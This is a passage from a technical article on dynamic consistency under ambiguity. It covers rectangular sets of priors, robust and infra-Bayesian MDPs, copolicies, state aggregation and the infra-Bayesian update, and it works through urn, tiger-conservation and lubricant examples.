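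An agent that expects to switch in this way in effect holds "red or green" from the start, which is worth 1/3, while sticking to "blue or green" would be worth 2/3. By its own standard, it should therefore pay up to 1/3 not to hear the news. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, count the positive value of information among the benefits of dynamic consistency, along with immunity to Dutch books, which are combinations of bets that lose money for certain.

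### Recursive multiple priors

Epstein and Schneider started from a theory for a single decision, which Gilboa and Schmeidler had published in 1989. In that theory the agent has a set of priors and ranks options by their lowest expected utility. To extend it over time, Epstein and Schneider fix an event tree, which lays down what the agent can learn and in which order. A plan assigns consumption to every node of the tree, and the agent has a preference ordering over plans at every node. They impose five axioms:

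1. **Conditional preference.** The ordering at a node depends only on the information available there and on payoffs that can still occur.
2. **Multiple priors.** Each ordering satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, adapted to plans.
3. **Risk preference.** The ranking of lotteries with known odds is the same in every state and at every date.
4. **Dynamic consistency.** If two plans agree up to now and one is at least as good at every possible next node, it is at least as good now. It is strictly better now if it is strictly better at next nodes that the agent does not rule out.
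5. **Full support.** The agent rules out no event in the tree. Epstein and Schneider adopt this one only for simplicity.

The definition of a rectangular set of priors is easiest to see at the first step of the tree. Suppose the agent first learns whether an event $F$ or its complement $F'$ has occurred. A rectangular set $\mathcal{P}$ contains every mixture

$$m(F)\,p(\cdot \mid F) + m(F')\,p'(\cdot \mid F')$$

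in which $m$, $p$ and $p'$ are members of $\mathcal{P}$. They may be three different members, one supplying the probability of the news and the others supplying what to believe after it. The same condition applies at every later node. Every prior already has this form, with $m = p = p'$, so a set can fail the condition only by being too small.

The main theorem is an equivalence. The five axioms hold exactly when there are a closed, convex, rectangular set of priors with full support, a discount factor $\gamma > 0$ and a utility function $u$ such that the agent values a plan $c$ at time $t$ by

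$$V_t(c) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_t} \mathbb{E}_p\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u(c_k)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_t$ is the set of original priors after Bayes' rule has done its work on each one. Preferences determine the set and the discount factor uniquely. Because the set is rectangular, the values also satisfy

$$V_t(c) = u(c_t) + \gamma \min_{m \in \mathcal{P}_t^{+1}} \mathbb{E}_m\left[V_{t+1}(c)\right],$$

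where $\mathcal{P}_t^{+1}$ contains only the agent's possible beliefs about the next node. This is the robust Bellman equation for a fixed plan, with no maximum over actions.

The recursion makes dynamic consistency easy to check, because the minimum cannot fall if a plan's value rises at some next nodes and falls at none.

Deriving rectangularity from the axioms is harder. Dynamic consistency implies that today's value depends on the future only through tomorrow's values, and that it rises with them. Epstein and Schneider show that this dependence must be a minimum over a set of one-step distributions. Applying these minima step by step gives a minimum over all combinations of one-step beliefs and beliefs about what follows. Two closed convex sets that produce the same worst-case values for every plan must be identical, so the agent's set contains all those combinations.

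An expected-utility agent has dynamically consistent preferences if and only if it updates its prior by Bayes' rule. If the agent has multiple priors, dynamic consistency also requires the set of priors to be rectangular.

A set of priors is rectangular only relative to a particular event tree. The urn's set is not rectangular if the agent first learns whether the ball is green, but it is if the agent first learns whether the ball is red. In the second case, every prior gives red a probability of 1/3, and after "not red" the probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 1. Any combination of these beliefs gives red 1/3 and splits the remaining 2/3 between blue and green, so it is already in the set. The order in which the agent learns the facts therefore determines whether it changes its mind about the same bets.

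### Building the rectangular hull

Every set of priors has a rectangular hull, which is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. To construct the hull, we collect the one-step beliefs that the set allows at each node and combine them in every possible way.

In the urn, let $t$ be the probability that the ball is not green and $p$ the probability of red given "not green". Each can lie anywhere between 1/3 and 1. In the original set they are linked, because $tp$ is the probability of red and must equal 1/3. The hull removes the link and contains every distribution

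$$(\text{red},\ \text{blue},\ \text{green}) = \big(tp,\ \ t(1-p),\ \ 1-t\big), \qquad \tfrac13 \le t \le 1,\quad \tfrac13 \le p \le 1.$$

The probability of red now ranges from 1/9 to 1. Neither end of the range describes an urn with 30 red balls out of 90, because each combines probabilities from two different urns. The lower end, (1/9, 2/9, 6/9), uses the chance of green from an urn with no blue balls and the odds between red and blue from an urn with 60 blue balls. The upper end, (1, 0, 0), uses the chance of green from an urn with no green balls and the odds between red and blue from an urn with no blue balls.

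| Bet | Original set, beforehand | After "not green" | Hull, beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or green | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |

With the hull, the agent chooses "red or green" beforehand and keeps to it. Updating the hull gives the same beliefs after the news as updating the original set, so the middle column does not change. The agent is now consistent because its first choice has changed to match its later one.

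The last row of the table is harder to accept. The agent knows that red wins with probability 1/3 and "blue or green" with probability 2/3, so neither bet is ambiguous. It nevertheless prefers red, which it values at 1/9, to "blue or green", which it values at 0. The value of "blue or green" falls less with the narrower range of 15 to 45 blue balls. In slides for a talk on the same work, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021) calculate that it falls from 2/3 to 4/9 while "red or green" stays at 1/2, so the preference between those two bets still reverses.

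### From priors over histories to kernels

Iyengar credits a 2001 version of Epstein and Schneider's work as the motivation for his rectangularity assumption. He adds that the economists had sought an axiomatic justification for uncertain priors, but had not offered a way to select the set of priors or an efficient way to solve the resulting problem.

The two conditions apply to different objects. Epstein and Schneider's set contains probability distributions over whole histories, and the agent's choices affect what it receives but not which events occur. In an MDP, the action changes the transition probabilities, so each state-action pair has its own set of one-step distributions. A policy and these sets together produce a set of distributions over histories, and Iyengar assumes that this set contains every product of the allowed one-step distributions. For a fixed policy, the sets for the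 state-action pairs correspond to Epstein and Schneider's one-step beliefs.

The translation leaves several differences:

- One-step beliefs in recursive multiple priors may depend on the whole history, whereas in a robust MDP they depend on the current state and action (and, over a finite horizon, possibly on the date).
- A kernel already lists what to expect in every state. A robust MDP therefore needs no Bayesian updating and can include transitions of probability zero, such as recovery from extinction.
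- A product of sets of kernels need not give a rectangular set of priors if Nature must keep to one kernel for ever. Suppose the tigers' yearly risk without management is fixed somewhere between 0.08 and 0.2. No such risk gives 0.08 in the first year and 0.2 in the second, but a rectangular set of priors has to include that combination. With discounting over an infinite horizon, the robust value is the same either way.

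The event tree also explains the difference between (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets. Suppose a policy picks actions at random. If the tree reveals the action and the next state together, an s-rectangular set still gives a rectangular set of priors, even if it links the actions of one state, because the link lies within a single step. If the tree reveals the action first, rectangularity requires that any belief after one action can be combined with any belief after another, and only an (s,a)-rectangular set allows this.

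Shapiro, in *Rectangular sets of probability measures*, takes the decomposition of the worst case as the definition. Let $Z$ be a total reward and $X$ the first piece of information. With costs and maxima turned into rewards and minima, every set of priors satisfies

$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_p[Z] \;\ge\; \min_{m \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_m\Big[\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_p[Z \mid X]\Big],$$

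because the right-hand side lets Nature choose again after $X$. Shapiro calls the set rectangular if the two sides are equal for every reward in a given class. A set can thus be rectangular for some rewards and not for others. For the urn, both sides equal 1/3 if $Z$ is "red or green", but they are 2/3 and 0 if $Z$ is "blue or green". A planner who cares about only one kind of reward may therefore be able to use a backward recursion without enlarging the set.

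In *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*, Li and Shapiro (2023) examine the same gap between a static formulation and a game, and attribute the connection between the two to rectangularity.

### Is consistency worth the lost facts?

The hull discards things the agent knows, which is the obvious objection to it. In the urn example, it discards the fact that a third of the balls are red, and in the lubricant example, the fact that the machine contains the same lubricant throughout. Iyengar considers rectangularity a minimal requirement for the robust versions of the standard results, but he too warns that it is "not always appropriate".

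Epstein and Schneider concede that, in the urn example, the hull reverses a ranking they find intuitive, and they conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings. They think trouble arises when people have firm intuitions about bets that the next piece of information will not settle. "Blue or green" is such a bet, since its result is still open after "not green". In many economic models, it is natural to specify beliefs one step at a time. For example, a random walk might go up by 1 with a probability between $(1-\kappa)/2$ and $(1+\kappa)/2$, and otherwise down by 1, where $\kappa$ measures the ambiguity. Any step-by-step specification generates a rectangular set, and Epstein and Schneider see no conflict with intuition in these models.

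They also distinguish the probability laws that an agent thinks possible from the set of priors that represents its preferences. The second set may be larger, because it also reflects the agent's reasoning by backward induction. On this view, including (1, 0, 0) in the second set doesn't mean the agent thinks the urn might hold only red balls. This answers the objection that the agent believes something false, but the agent still turns down a known 2/3 chance for a known 1/3 chance.

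Bastianello and colleagues argue that the hull is worth accepting for the sake of consistency. They picture the priors as a group of experts. If all experts prefer one policy, the decision-maker adopts it. If they disagree, the decision-maker goes by the lowest expected utility. To prevent reversals, Bastianello and colleagues add experts under three conditions. The original experts keep their veto. The larger group upholds every comparison between a sure amount and a bet on the coming news on which the original experts agreed. It also upholds every ranking on which they would agree after the news. The largest group that meets these conditions is the rectangular hull. Each new expert takes the probabilities of the news from one old expert and the beliefs after each possible piece of news from others. The hull therefore adds no new opinions about the news or about what follows it, and loses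 only the links between the two.

Ceron and Vergopoulos reach the hull from different axioms, and their example shows how much those links can affect the value of a bet. An urn holds 100 balls, with as many red as yellow and as many blue as pink. A bet on "blue or yellow" therefore wins with probability exactly 1/2. The agent will first learn whether the ball is one of the red and blue balls or one of the yellow and pink ones. After either announcement, the chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1. The hull lets the share of red differ from the share of yellow, so the bet is worth 0 before the announcement.

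These arguments require the rectangular hull only for someone who wants consistency in the first place. Bastianello and colleagues regard consistency as a basic part of rationality, but they quote Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, who find it compelling only where ambiguity does not affect the comparison. On that view, a person may reasonably prefer "blue or green" at first and red after "not green". Ceron and Vergopoulos cite another complaint, from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, that a theory of updating should not cover only the cases in which it works and give no answer when the order of information changes slightly. The complaint applies here, since asking "red or not?" before "green or not?" removes the problem. The need for the hull also depends on the first axiom, which excludes payoffs that can no longer occur. Some updating rules, including the infra-Bayesian one, avoid the hull by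 letting such payoffs count.

### When does Nature choose?

Grünwald and Halpern (2014) argue in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* that the apparent inconsistency comes from confusing two games. In both, Nature (a bookie, in their version) picks a distribution from the set to hurt the agent. In the first game, Nature picks before anyone sees the news, and the agent can protect itself by taking the worst case beforehand. In the second, Nature picks afterwards, and the agent can protect itself by updating every prior and then taking the worst case. An agent that knows which game it is in has a best strategy and no reason to abandon it when the news arrives. News can hurt the agent in the second game because Nature can also use it when picking the distribution.

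Their main example is a prediction task. A quantity $Y$ equals 1 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 0. The agent sees another quantity $X$, also 0 or 1, whose relation to $Y$ is completely unknown. It then predicts $Y$ and earns 1 if it is correct. If Nature chooses early, the agent should ignore $X$ and always predict 1, which guarantees an expected reward of 2/3. If Nature chooses late, every probability for $Y$ is possible after either value of $X$, and the agent's best option is to predict by tossing a fair coin, which guarantees an expected reward of 1/2.

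The urn works the same way if the agent may randomize. After "not green", a fair coin toss between blue and red guarantees 1/2 against a late choice, which is better than the 1/3 from red alone. Against an early choice, planning to toss that coin guarantees only 1/2 overall, while staying with "blue or green" guarantees 2/3. A physical urn is filled before the draw, so an early choice describes it more naturally, and the agent should keep its bet on "blue or green".

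Rectangularity removes the difference between the games. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set equals its hull, every decision rule that is best after the observation is also best before it. If every prior also gives every possible observation a positive probability, then every rule that is best before the observation is also best after it. Their proof covers a single observation and finitely many outcomes and actions, and it does not require convexity.

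Without rectangularity, a rule that is best after an observation can still be best beforehand. Suppose $Y$ is fixed at either 0 or 1, the agent does not know which, and $X$ is an unrelated fair coin. The set of these two possible distributions is not rectangular, since its rectangular hull includes the case where $Y$ always equals $X$. In a choice between two actions, any rule that is best after seeing $X$ is still best beforehand. Epstein and Schneider's condition is stricter because it covers the whole ranking of plans. Before $X$ is seen, predicting that $Y$ equals $X$ guarantees a 1/2 chance of being right, the same as guessing by tossing a separate coin, but once $X$ is known that prediction guarantees nothing.

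A robust MDP with a rectangular set corresponds to the game in which Nature chooses late, and chooses again after every transition. That suits a hazard that can change from one period to the next, such as poaching. It suits the lubricant badly, because whoever serviced the machine chose the lubricant before the machine started running.

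## Is an infra-MDP the same thing as a rectangular robust MDP?

A crisp infra-MDP and an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP with closed convex sets are the same for planning, because they have the same maximin value and the same optimal stationary policies. However, in an infra-MDP Nature always chooses again after every action, while in many papers on robust MDPs Nature fixes one kernel at the start. The two models also have different uses.

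### The definition

A crisp infra-MDP has a finite set of states, a starting state $s_0$, a finite set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$. Its kernel $T$ gives each state-action pair a credal set $T(s,a)$ of distributions over next states. An environment satisfies the infra-MDP if the next state always follows some distribution in $T(s,a)$, whatever happened earlier. If every $T(s,a)$ contains just one distribution, the infra-MDP is an ordinary MDP.

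The definition gives one set per state-action pair and no way to link two sets. The kernels that take one distribution from each set therefore form the product $\prod_{(s,a)} T(s,a)$, which is (s,a)-rectangular. Conversely, any (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP with compact sets becomes an infra-MDP when each $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ is replaced with its convex hull, which changes no worst-case expectation. The lubricant model has no exact translation, because an infra-MDP would let Nature use one lubricant for a new machine and the other for a worn one.

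Appel and Kosoy use a slightly richer kernel, which may change with the time step and returns a credal set over the reward and the next state together. Suppose a supplier sends a spare part either late, which forfeits this period's reward of 1, or on time but faulty, which leaves the machine in poor condition. A machine in good condition is worth 5 and one in poor condition is worth 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a late part is worth $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ and a faulty one $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$, so the worst case is 2.8. Separate sets for the reward and the next state would let Nature send a part that is both late and faulty, worth only 1.8. The simpler kernel can handle the same problem if the next state records the reward and the agent collects it one step later. This multiplies all values by $\gamma$ and leaves their ranking unchanged.

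### Copolicies and causal laws

A copolicy $\sigma$ is Nature's counterpart to a policy. For every history $h$ that ends in state $s$, and every action $a$, it picks a distribution $\sigma(h,a)$ from $T(s,a)$. Appel and Kosoy call it a selection. The distribution can depend on the actions the agent has taken, including the current one, but not on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. An ordinary MDP has exactly one copolicy.

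A policy $\pi$ and a copolicy $\sigma$ together determine a probability distribution $\sigma\pi$ over infinite histories. The infra-MDP's causal law collects these distributions for each policy:

$$\Lambda(\pi) = \overline{\mathrm{conv}}\,\{\sigma\pi : \sigma \text{ is a copolicy}\},$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{conv}}$ is the closed convex hull. More generally, a crisp causal law is a map from policies to credal sets over histories that comes from a set of environments in this way. An environment here is any rule that gives the distribution of the next observation, given the past and the current action. For an infra-MDP, taking the hull adds nothing. If we mix two of the distributions $\sigma\pi$, the probabilities of the next state after any history are a weighted average of two members of $T(s,a)$. The average is also in $T(s,a)$, so the mixture already comes from some copolicy.

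Suppose the conservation group does nothing for two years, and the risks of extinction in the first and second year are $p_1$ and $p_2$. The tigers survive the first year and die out in the second with probability $(1-p_1)p_2$. If the risk is the same in both years, this is between 0.0736 and 0.16. A copolicy can use a different risk each year, which widens the range to between 0.064 and 0.184.

Because a copolicy can combine any first step with any continuation, $\Lambda(\pi)$ is a rectangular set of priors in Epstein and Schneider's sense. If $G$ is the total discounted reward, its worst-case expectation splits at any time $n$:

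$$\min_{\mu \in \Lambda(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[G] \;=\; \min_{\mu \in \Lambda_n(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu}\Big[\min_{\nu \in \Lambda_h(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_\nu[G]\Big].$$

Here $\Lambda_n(\pi)$ covers the first $n$ steps and $\Lambda_h(\pi)$ covers what can follow the history $h$. This is Shapiro's decomposition of the worst case, and in the 2005 theory the same step moves Nature's later choices inside the expectation. Iyengar had to assume a product over periods to justify this step, but in an infra-MDP it follows from the definition of a copolicy.

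### The recursion and its optimal policies

Let $V_n(s)$ be the most that the agent can guarantee from period $n$ onwards, and let $N$ be the last period. Starting from $V_{N+1} = 0$, we work backwards:

$$V_n(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{\theta \in T(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \theta}\big[V_{n+1}(s')\big] \Big].$$

This is one application of the robust Bellman operator. The calculation must include the current reward, even though Nature cannot affect it. If a tiger group with two years left omitted it, the group would prefer managing to doing nothing, although doing nothing guarantees more.

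Nature replies with a distribution that minimizes the agent's expected value over the whole future, not just the next reward. Suppose Nature can send the agent to a state that gives a reward of 1 once and then nothing, or to a state that gives nothing once and then a reward of 1 in every later period. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first state has value 1 and the second has value 9, so the worst reply is to send the agent to the first state, even though its immediate reward is higher.

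Over an infinite horizon, every infra-MDP with finitely many states and actions has a stationary optimal policy. The infra-Bayesian proof starts from any optimal policy and uses the splitting identity to show that switching at some time to a policy that is optimal from the current state cannot lower the agent's worst-case expectation. Repeating the switch eventually removes all dependence on the past. Iyengar proved the same result using the contraction argument. The two results describe the same policies because a Nature that remembers the past can do no more damage than one that picks a single kernel in advance.

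### Does it help Nature to adapt?

Write $J(\pi,\sigma)$ for the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ against copolicy $\sigma$, and let $\mathcal{U} = \prod_{(s,a)} T(s,a)$. As before, $V^*$ is the solution of the robust Bellman equation, $\pi^*$ is the stationary policy that attains its maxima, and $P^*$ is the kernel that attains its minima. Then

$$V^*(s_0) \;\le\; \max_\pi \min_\sigma J(\pi,\sigma) \;\le\; \max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi,P) \;\le\; V^*(s_0).$$

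The two outer inequalities come from the earlier duality argument. The policy $\pi^*$ guarantees $V^*(s_0)$ whatever distribution Nature picks in each period, even if those picks depend on the past. No policy earns more than $V^*(s_0)$ against $P^*$. The middle inequality holds because every kernel in $\mathcal{U}$ is also a copolicy, so Nature has fewer options when limited to fixed kernels. Since the chain begins and ends with the same number, all four quantities are equal.

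The proof compares only the best guarantees, and a bad policy may do worse against a copolicy than against any fixed kernel. Suppose a coin lands heads with a probability that can be anything from 0 to 1, and after each toss the agent can take a payment of 1 or leave it. One policy takes the payment only after heads in the first round and only after tails in the second. Against any fixed bias, this policy earns an expected total of 1 over the two rounds. A copolicy can produce tails and then heads, so that the policy earns nothing. Taking every payment earns 2 whether or not the bias is fixed. Grand-Clément shows that this gap cannot occur for a stationary policy over an infinite horizon with discounting. Once the agent's policy is fixed, Nature faces an MDP whose states are the pairs $(s,a)$, and it has an optimal choice that is stationary.

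*Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces* (2024) includes a version of this result for continuous states. The controller and Nature can each use history-dependent, Markov or stationary strategies, and all nine pairings have the same value if Nature sees the current action. Otherwise the values can differ, as in the earlier example where the decision-maker learns a fixed $p$ from its first move. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar counterexample. The values cannot differ in an infra-MDP, because Nature can respond to each action separately.

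Without rectangularity, the difference between a fixed and an adaptive Nature can be very large. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states and a single action, in which the agent earns 1 whenever the state stays the same. One kernel always leads to the first state and the other to the second, and Nature may also use any mixture of the two. The set is convex but not rectangular, because the chance of moving to the first state must be the same from both states. If Nature alternates between the two kernels, the state changes every period and the agent earns nothing. If Nature must keep to one mixture, the agent earns at least about 4.99 out of a possible 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

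Li and Shapiro separate the two problems in general, for finite horizons. In their static formulation, Nature fixes its kernels before the process starts. In their game formulation, Nature chooses a kernel in each state the process reaches, and its choice may depend on the history. They derive recursive equations for the game without always requiring rectangularity, and give conditions under which the static problem has the same value. The usual rectangular sets satisfy these conditions. The robust Bellman operator has a solution for every compact uncertainty set because that solution is the value of a game in which Nature chooses repeatedly. Rectangularity makes it the value of the static problem as well. An infra-MDP is defined as a game of this kind.

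The timing of Nature's choice also matters. Grand-Clément shows that if Nature chooses after seeing both the state and the action, any compact uncertainty set has the same value as the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it. This timing therefore turns any robust MDP with a compact uncertainty set into an infra-MDP, up to convex hulls, but it removes any links between different state-action pairs.

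### Reading it as a stochastic game

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953. In such a game, two players act in a system with states, and their actions determine the payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Grand-Clément writes that Satia and Lave noticed the connection between stochastic games and robust MDPs in their 1973 paper.

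To turn an infra-MDP into a game, we add a position between the agent's action and the next state. In state $s$, the agent picks $a$, and the game moves to the position $(s,a)$. Nature then picks a distribution $\theta$ from $T(s,a)$, the agent collects $r(s,a)$, and the next state follows $\theta$. If $T(s,a)$ is a polytope, Nature only needs to choose among its finitely many corners, because a linear function attains its minimum over a polytope at a corner.

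We can also turn a game into an infra-MDP. Suppose an opponent sees the agent's action and picks one of finitely many replies. Each reply gives a distribution over rewards and next states, and the convex hull of these distributions is the credal set for that state and action. This requires Appel and Kosoy's joint kernel, since the opponent's reply may affect both the reward and the next state.

This translation works only if the opponent moves second. Games with simultaneous moves correspond to s-rectangular sets, where the agent may gain by randomising. We can still write these games as infra-MDPs if we count every lottery over actions as an action, but then the action set is infinite.

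Players in a stochastic game can randomise their moves and see each other's past moves. Randomising does not help Nature in an infra-MDP, because the average of the distributions it might pick is also in $T(s,a)$. The agent sees only the resulting state, not the distribution Nature picked. For example, the conservation group observes whether the tigers survived but never learns what the risk was that year. Grand-Clément points out that hiding Nature's choices from the agent does not affect planning in the discounted problem, because both sides have optimal stationary strategies, which ignore the past. It does matter when the agent does not know the sets and has to learn, and Appel and Kosoy consider it unnatural to assume that the agent can observe Nature's choices.

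Some newer results in the robust literature also come from game theory. Game theorists have studied the long-run average reward, which does not discount the future, since the late 1950s. Grand-Clément uses their work to show that an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP with a finite set of kernels has a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal for average reward.

### One hypothesis among many

A robust planner usually has one uncertainty set, while an infra-Bayesian agent has many infra-MDPs as hypotheses and does not know in advance which are true. Several can be true at once, because a hypothesis is true if the environment's behaviour always stays within that hypothesis's credal sets.

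Suppose the tigers' yearly risk without management is always 0.09. Then the original hypothesis, that the risk lies between 0.08 and 0.2, is true, and so is a narrower one, that it lies between 0.08 and 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, management is the best choice under the original hypothesis and guarantees about 5.19. Under the narrower one, doing nothing is best and guarantees $1/(0.1 + 0.09)$, or about 5.26. A planner who merged both into one uncertainty set would get the original interval again, and so would manage every year. A learner that keeps the hypotheses separate can find out whether it can rely on the narrower one. As Appel and Kosoy note, an agent with low regret on every hypothesis earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. Their learner faces the same finite problem repeatedly, so it can keep learning after an extinction.

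Some infra-Bayesian hypotheses cannot be infra-MDPs. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 1/4 or 3/4 on every toss, and nobody knows which. For either coin, the first two tosses match with probability $1/16 + 9/16 = 5/8$, and every mixture of the two gives the same probability. An infra-MDP for this coin would have to allow both biases after each possible first toss. A copolicy could then give heads a probability of 1/4 after heads and 3/4 after tails, which lowers the chance of a match to 1/4. This remains true even if every history counts as a separate state. Therefore, no infra-MDP with observable states can express the causal law of the two coins, though models with hidden states can.

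Infra-Bayesianism also has non-crisp beliefs, which can scale a distribution's expected reward and add a constant to it. The kernel of a crisp infra-MDP has no scaling factors or added constants.

### Merging states

An infra-MDP can also be a simplified description of an ordinary MDP that is too large to handle. We group the states of the large MDP and treat each group as a single state of a smaller model. For a group $g$ and an action $a$, the credal set $T(g,a)$ is the convex hull of the distributions over next groups that result from taking $a$ in each state of $g$.

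The tiger model can arise in this way. Suppose the full MDP has three states: connected, fragmented and extinct. If the group does nothing, the yearly risk of extinction is 0.08 for a connected population and 0.2 for a fragmented one. If it manages the population, the risk is 0.06 in both cases. Merging the two living states into "extant" makes the credal set for doing nothing exactly the interval from 0.08 to 0.2, and leaves a single distribution in the set for managing.

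Any guarantee for the small model also holds in the full MDP if the reward is the same throughout each group. (If the reward differs, the differences can go into a joint kernel.) Given the history of groups and actions, each state in the current group has some probability of being the true one. The distribution over next groups is then a weighted average of these states' distributions, which lies in the credal set because the set is convex. The full MDP therefore behaves like a copolicy.

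The copolicy may have to depend on history even though the full MDP does not. Suppose a population is either connected or fragmented, with equal probability, and never switches between the two. If the group does nothing, the risk is 0.14 in the first year. Surviving that year is evidence for the connected state, so the risk falls to about 0.136 in the second year and keeps falling after that. No fixed kernel on the two merged states gives this pattern.

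Merging states can lower the agent's value. Suppose instead that each year a surviving population is equally likely to become connected or fragmented. A group that can observe the difference should manage only when the population is fragmented, which is worth about 5.52 on average with $\gamma = 0.9$. Managing every year, the optimal policy in the merged model, is worth 5.19. Doing nothing every year is worth only 4.42, so the loss comes entirely from treating the two states alike.

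Petrik and Subramanian developed this construction from robust MDPs in *RAAM* to solve very large problems approximately. Nature chooses how much weight to put on each original state within a group, and a parameter $\omega$ limits the L1 distance between Nature's weights and a set of reference weights. With $\omega = 0$, the weights are fixed, as in ordinary state aggregation. With $\omega = 2$, Nature can choose any weights, and the model is the same as the infra-MDP above.

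Petrik and Subramanian also prove that, with $\omega = 2$, a policy's robust return never exceeds its true return. They then compare the policy that their method finds with the best policy that takes the same action throughout each group. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest error with which a function that is constant on each group can approximate the optimal value function. The loss is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \quad\text{with the robust model, and}\quad \frac{4\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} \quad\text{with fixed weights.}$$

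With $\gamma = 0.9$, these bounds are $20\varepsilon$ and $360\varepsilon$. Both are tight, meaning that the loss comes arbitrarily close to them in some problems. Fixed weights can make a bad policy look good by giving too little weight to the states where it does badly. Using the worst case lowers the estimated value of such policies, so the planner is less likely to choose them.

Petrik and Subramanian's method builds the small model from sampled transitions between the original states, so whoever uses it must be able to tell those states apart. An infra-Bayesian agent can start with hypotheses about groups of states, without having to describe the states inside them.

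## Does infra-Bayesian updating need rectangular sets?

An infra-Bayesian agent can keep its choices consistent without rectangular sets because it updates its beliefs differently, but it still needs rectangularity to plan backwards from state to state. This distinction matters for hypotheses whose credal sets are not rectangular, such as the two coins, but not for a crisp infra-MDP, whose causal law is always rectangular.

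### The update, step by step

Suppose an agent has a credal set $C$, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent learns that an event $L$ has occurred. Let $g$ be the reward that its plan would have earned if $L$ had not occurred. The update has three steps:

1. Restrict each prior $\mu$ in $C$ to $L$ by deleting the probability outside $L$. Bayes' rule would scale the remainder up to 1, but this update leaves it as it is. A prior that made $L$ unlikely therefore keeps only a little probability.
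2. Attach a constant to each restricted prior. The constant is the part of the plan's expected reward under $\mu$ that came from outcomes outside $L$.
3. Rescale the whole set together, with one shift and one factor, so that a certain reward of 0 after $L$ is worth 0 and a certain reward of 1 is worth 1.

After the first two steps, an option that pays $f$ within $L$ has the value

$$W(f) = \min_{\mu \in C} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[f\,\mathbf{1}_{L}\big] + \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[g\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{not } L}\big] \Big\},$$

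and the third step turns this into

$$\frac{W(f) - W(0)}{W(1) - W(0)}.$$

$W(f)$ is also the worst-case value, before the news, of the plan that yields $f$ if $L$ occurs and $g$ otherwise. Since the rescaling is the same for every option, the agent ranks its options after the news exactly as it ranked the corresponding plans before, whatever the shape of $C$. The update fails only if $W(1) = W(0)$, in which case nothing the agent receives after $L$ can change its worst-case value.

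If $C$ contains a single prior, the constant cancels and the update reduces to Bayes' rule. With several priors, the constant can't be cancelled because it differs between them and so affects which one is worst.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) presents the first learning agent that uses this update. The update's first two steps are linear, so they create no new corners, and the agent only has to store and update the corners of its set. So far the agent handles only problems without states, such as choosing repeatedly among actions with unknown rewards.

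### The urn under this update

In the urn, red has probability 1/3, blue has some probability $b$ between 0 and 2/3, and green has the rest. The bets on "blue or green" and "red or green" both pay 1 on green, so $g = 1$. After the news "not green", each prior keeps probability 1/3 on red and $b$ on blue, and its constant is $2/3 - b$.

Staying with blue is worth $b + (2/3 - b) = 2/3$, whatever $b$ is. Switching to red is worth $1/3 + (2/3 - b) = 1 - b$, which is 1/3 at worst. The third step changes nothing, since $W(0) = 0$ and $W(1) = 1$. The agent therefore keeps its original bet without having to replace its set with the rectangular hull.

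The constant preserves the hedge between blue and green. Without it, blue would be worth only the smallest possible $b$, which is 0.

With the narrower range of 15 to 45 blue balls, the third step does change the numbers. Before rescaling, blue is worth 2/3 and red 1/2, with $W(0) = 1/6$ and $W(1) = 1$. After rescaling, blue is worth 3/5 and red 2/5, so blue still ranks higher.

Now suppose green pays nothing, so the agent chooses between betting on blue and betting on red. Before the news arrives, red is the better bet. The table compares three ways of updating for the full range of $b$. One is maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the priors that gave the news the highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those.

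| | Green pays 1 | Green pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | blue 2/3, red 1/3 | blue 0, red 1/3 |
| Bayes' rule on every prior | blue 0, red 1/3 | blue 0, red 1/3 |
| Maximum likelihood | blue 2/3, red 1/3 | blue 2/3, red 1/3 |
| Infra-Bayesian | blue 2/3, red 1/3 | blue 0, red 1 |

Only the infra-Bayesian update keeps the original ranking in both columns. It gives red a value of 1 when green pays nothing, although red is not certain. In that column, a sure reward of 1 after "not green" has a worst-case value of only 1/3 before the update, because "not green" may have a probability of only 1/3. Red has the same worst case, so the update rescales both values to 1. These values can therefore rank options within a column, but they are not comparable across columns.

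### What the agent gives up

The updated belief is usually no longer crisp. The urn hides this when green pays 1, because $b = 2/3$ is then the worst case for every option, and the updated belief behaves like one ordinary distribution. Let green pay 1/2 instead. An option that pays $f_R$ on red and $f_B$ on blue now has the updated value

$$\min\left\{ \tfrac12 f_R + f_B,\;\; \tfrac12 f_R + \tfrac12 \right\}.$$

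A guaranteed reward of 1/2 is worth 3/4 by this formula. Under any credal set it would be worth exactly 1/2, so no credal set can represent the belief. The agent therefore has to store restricted priors with their constants. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* introduces such objects only in its fifth part, after developing infra-MDPs with credal sets alone.

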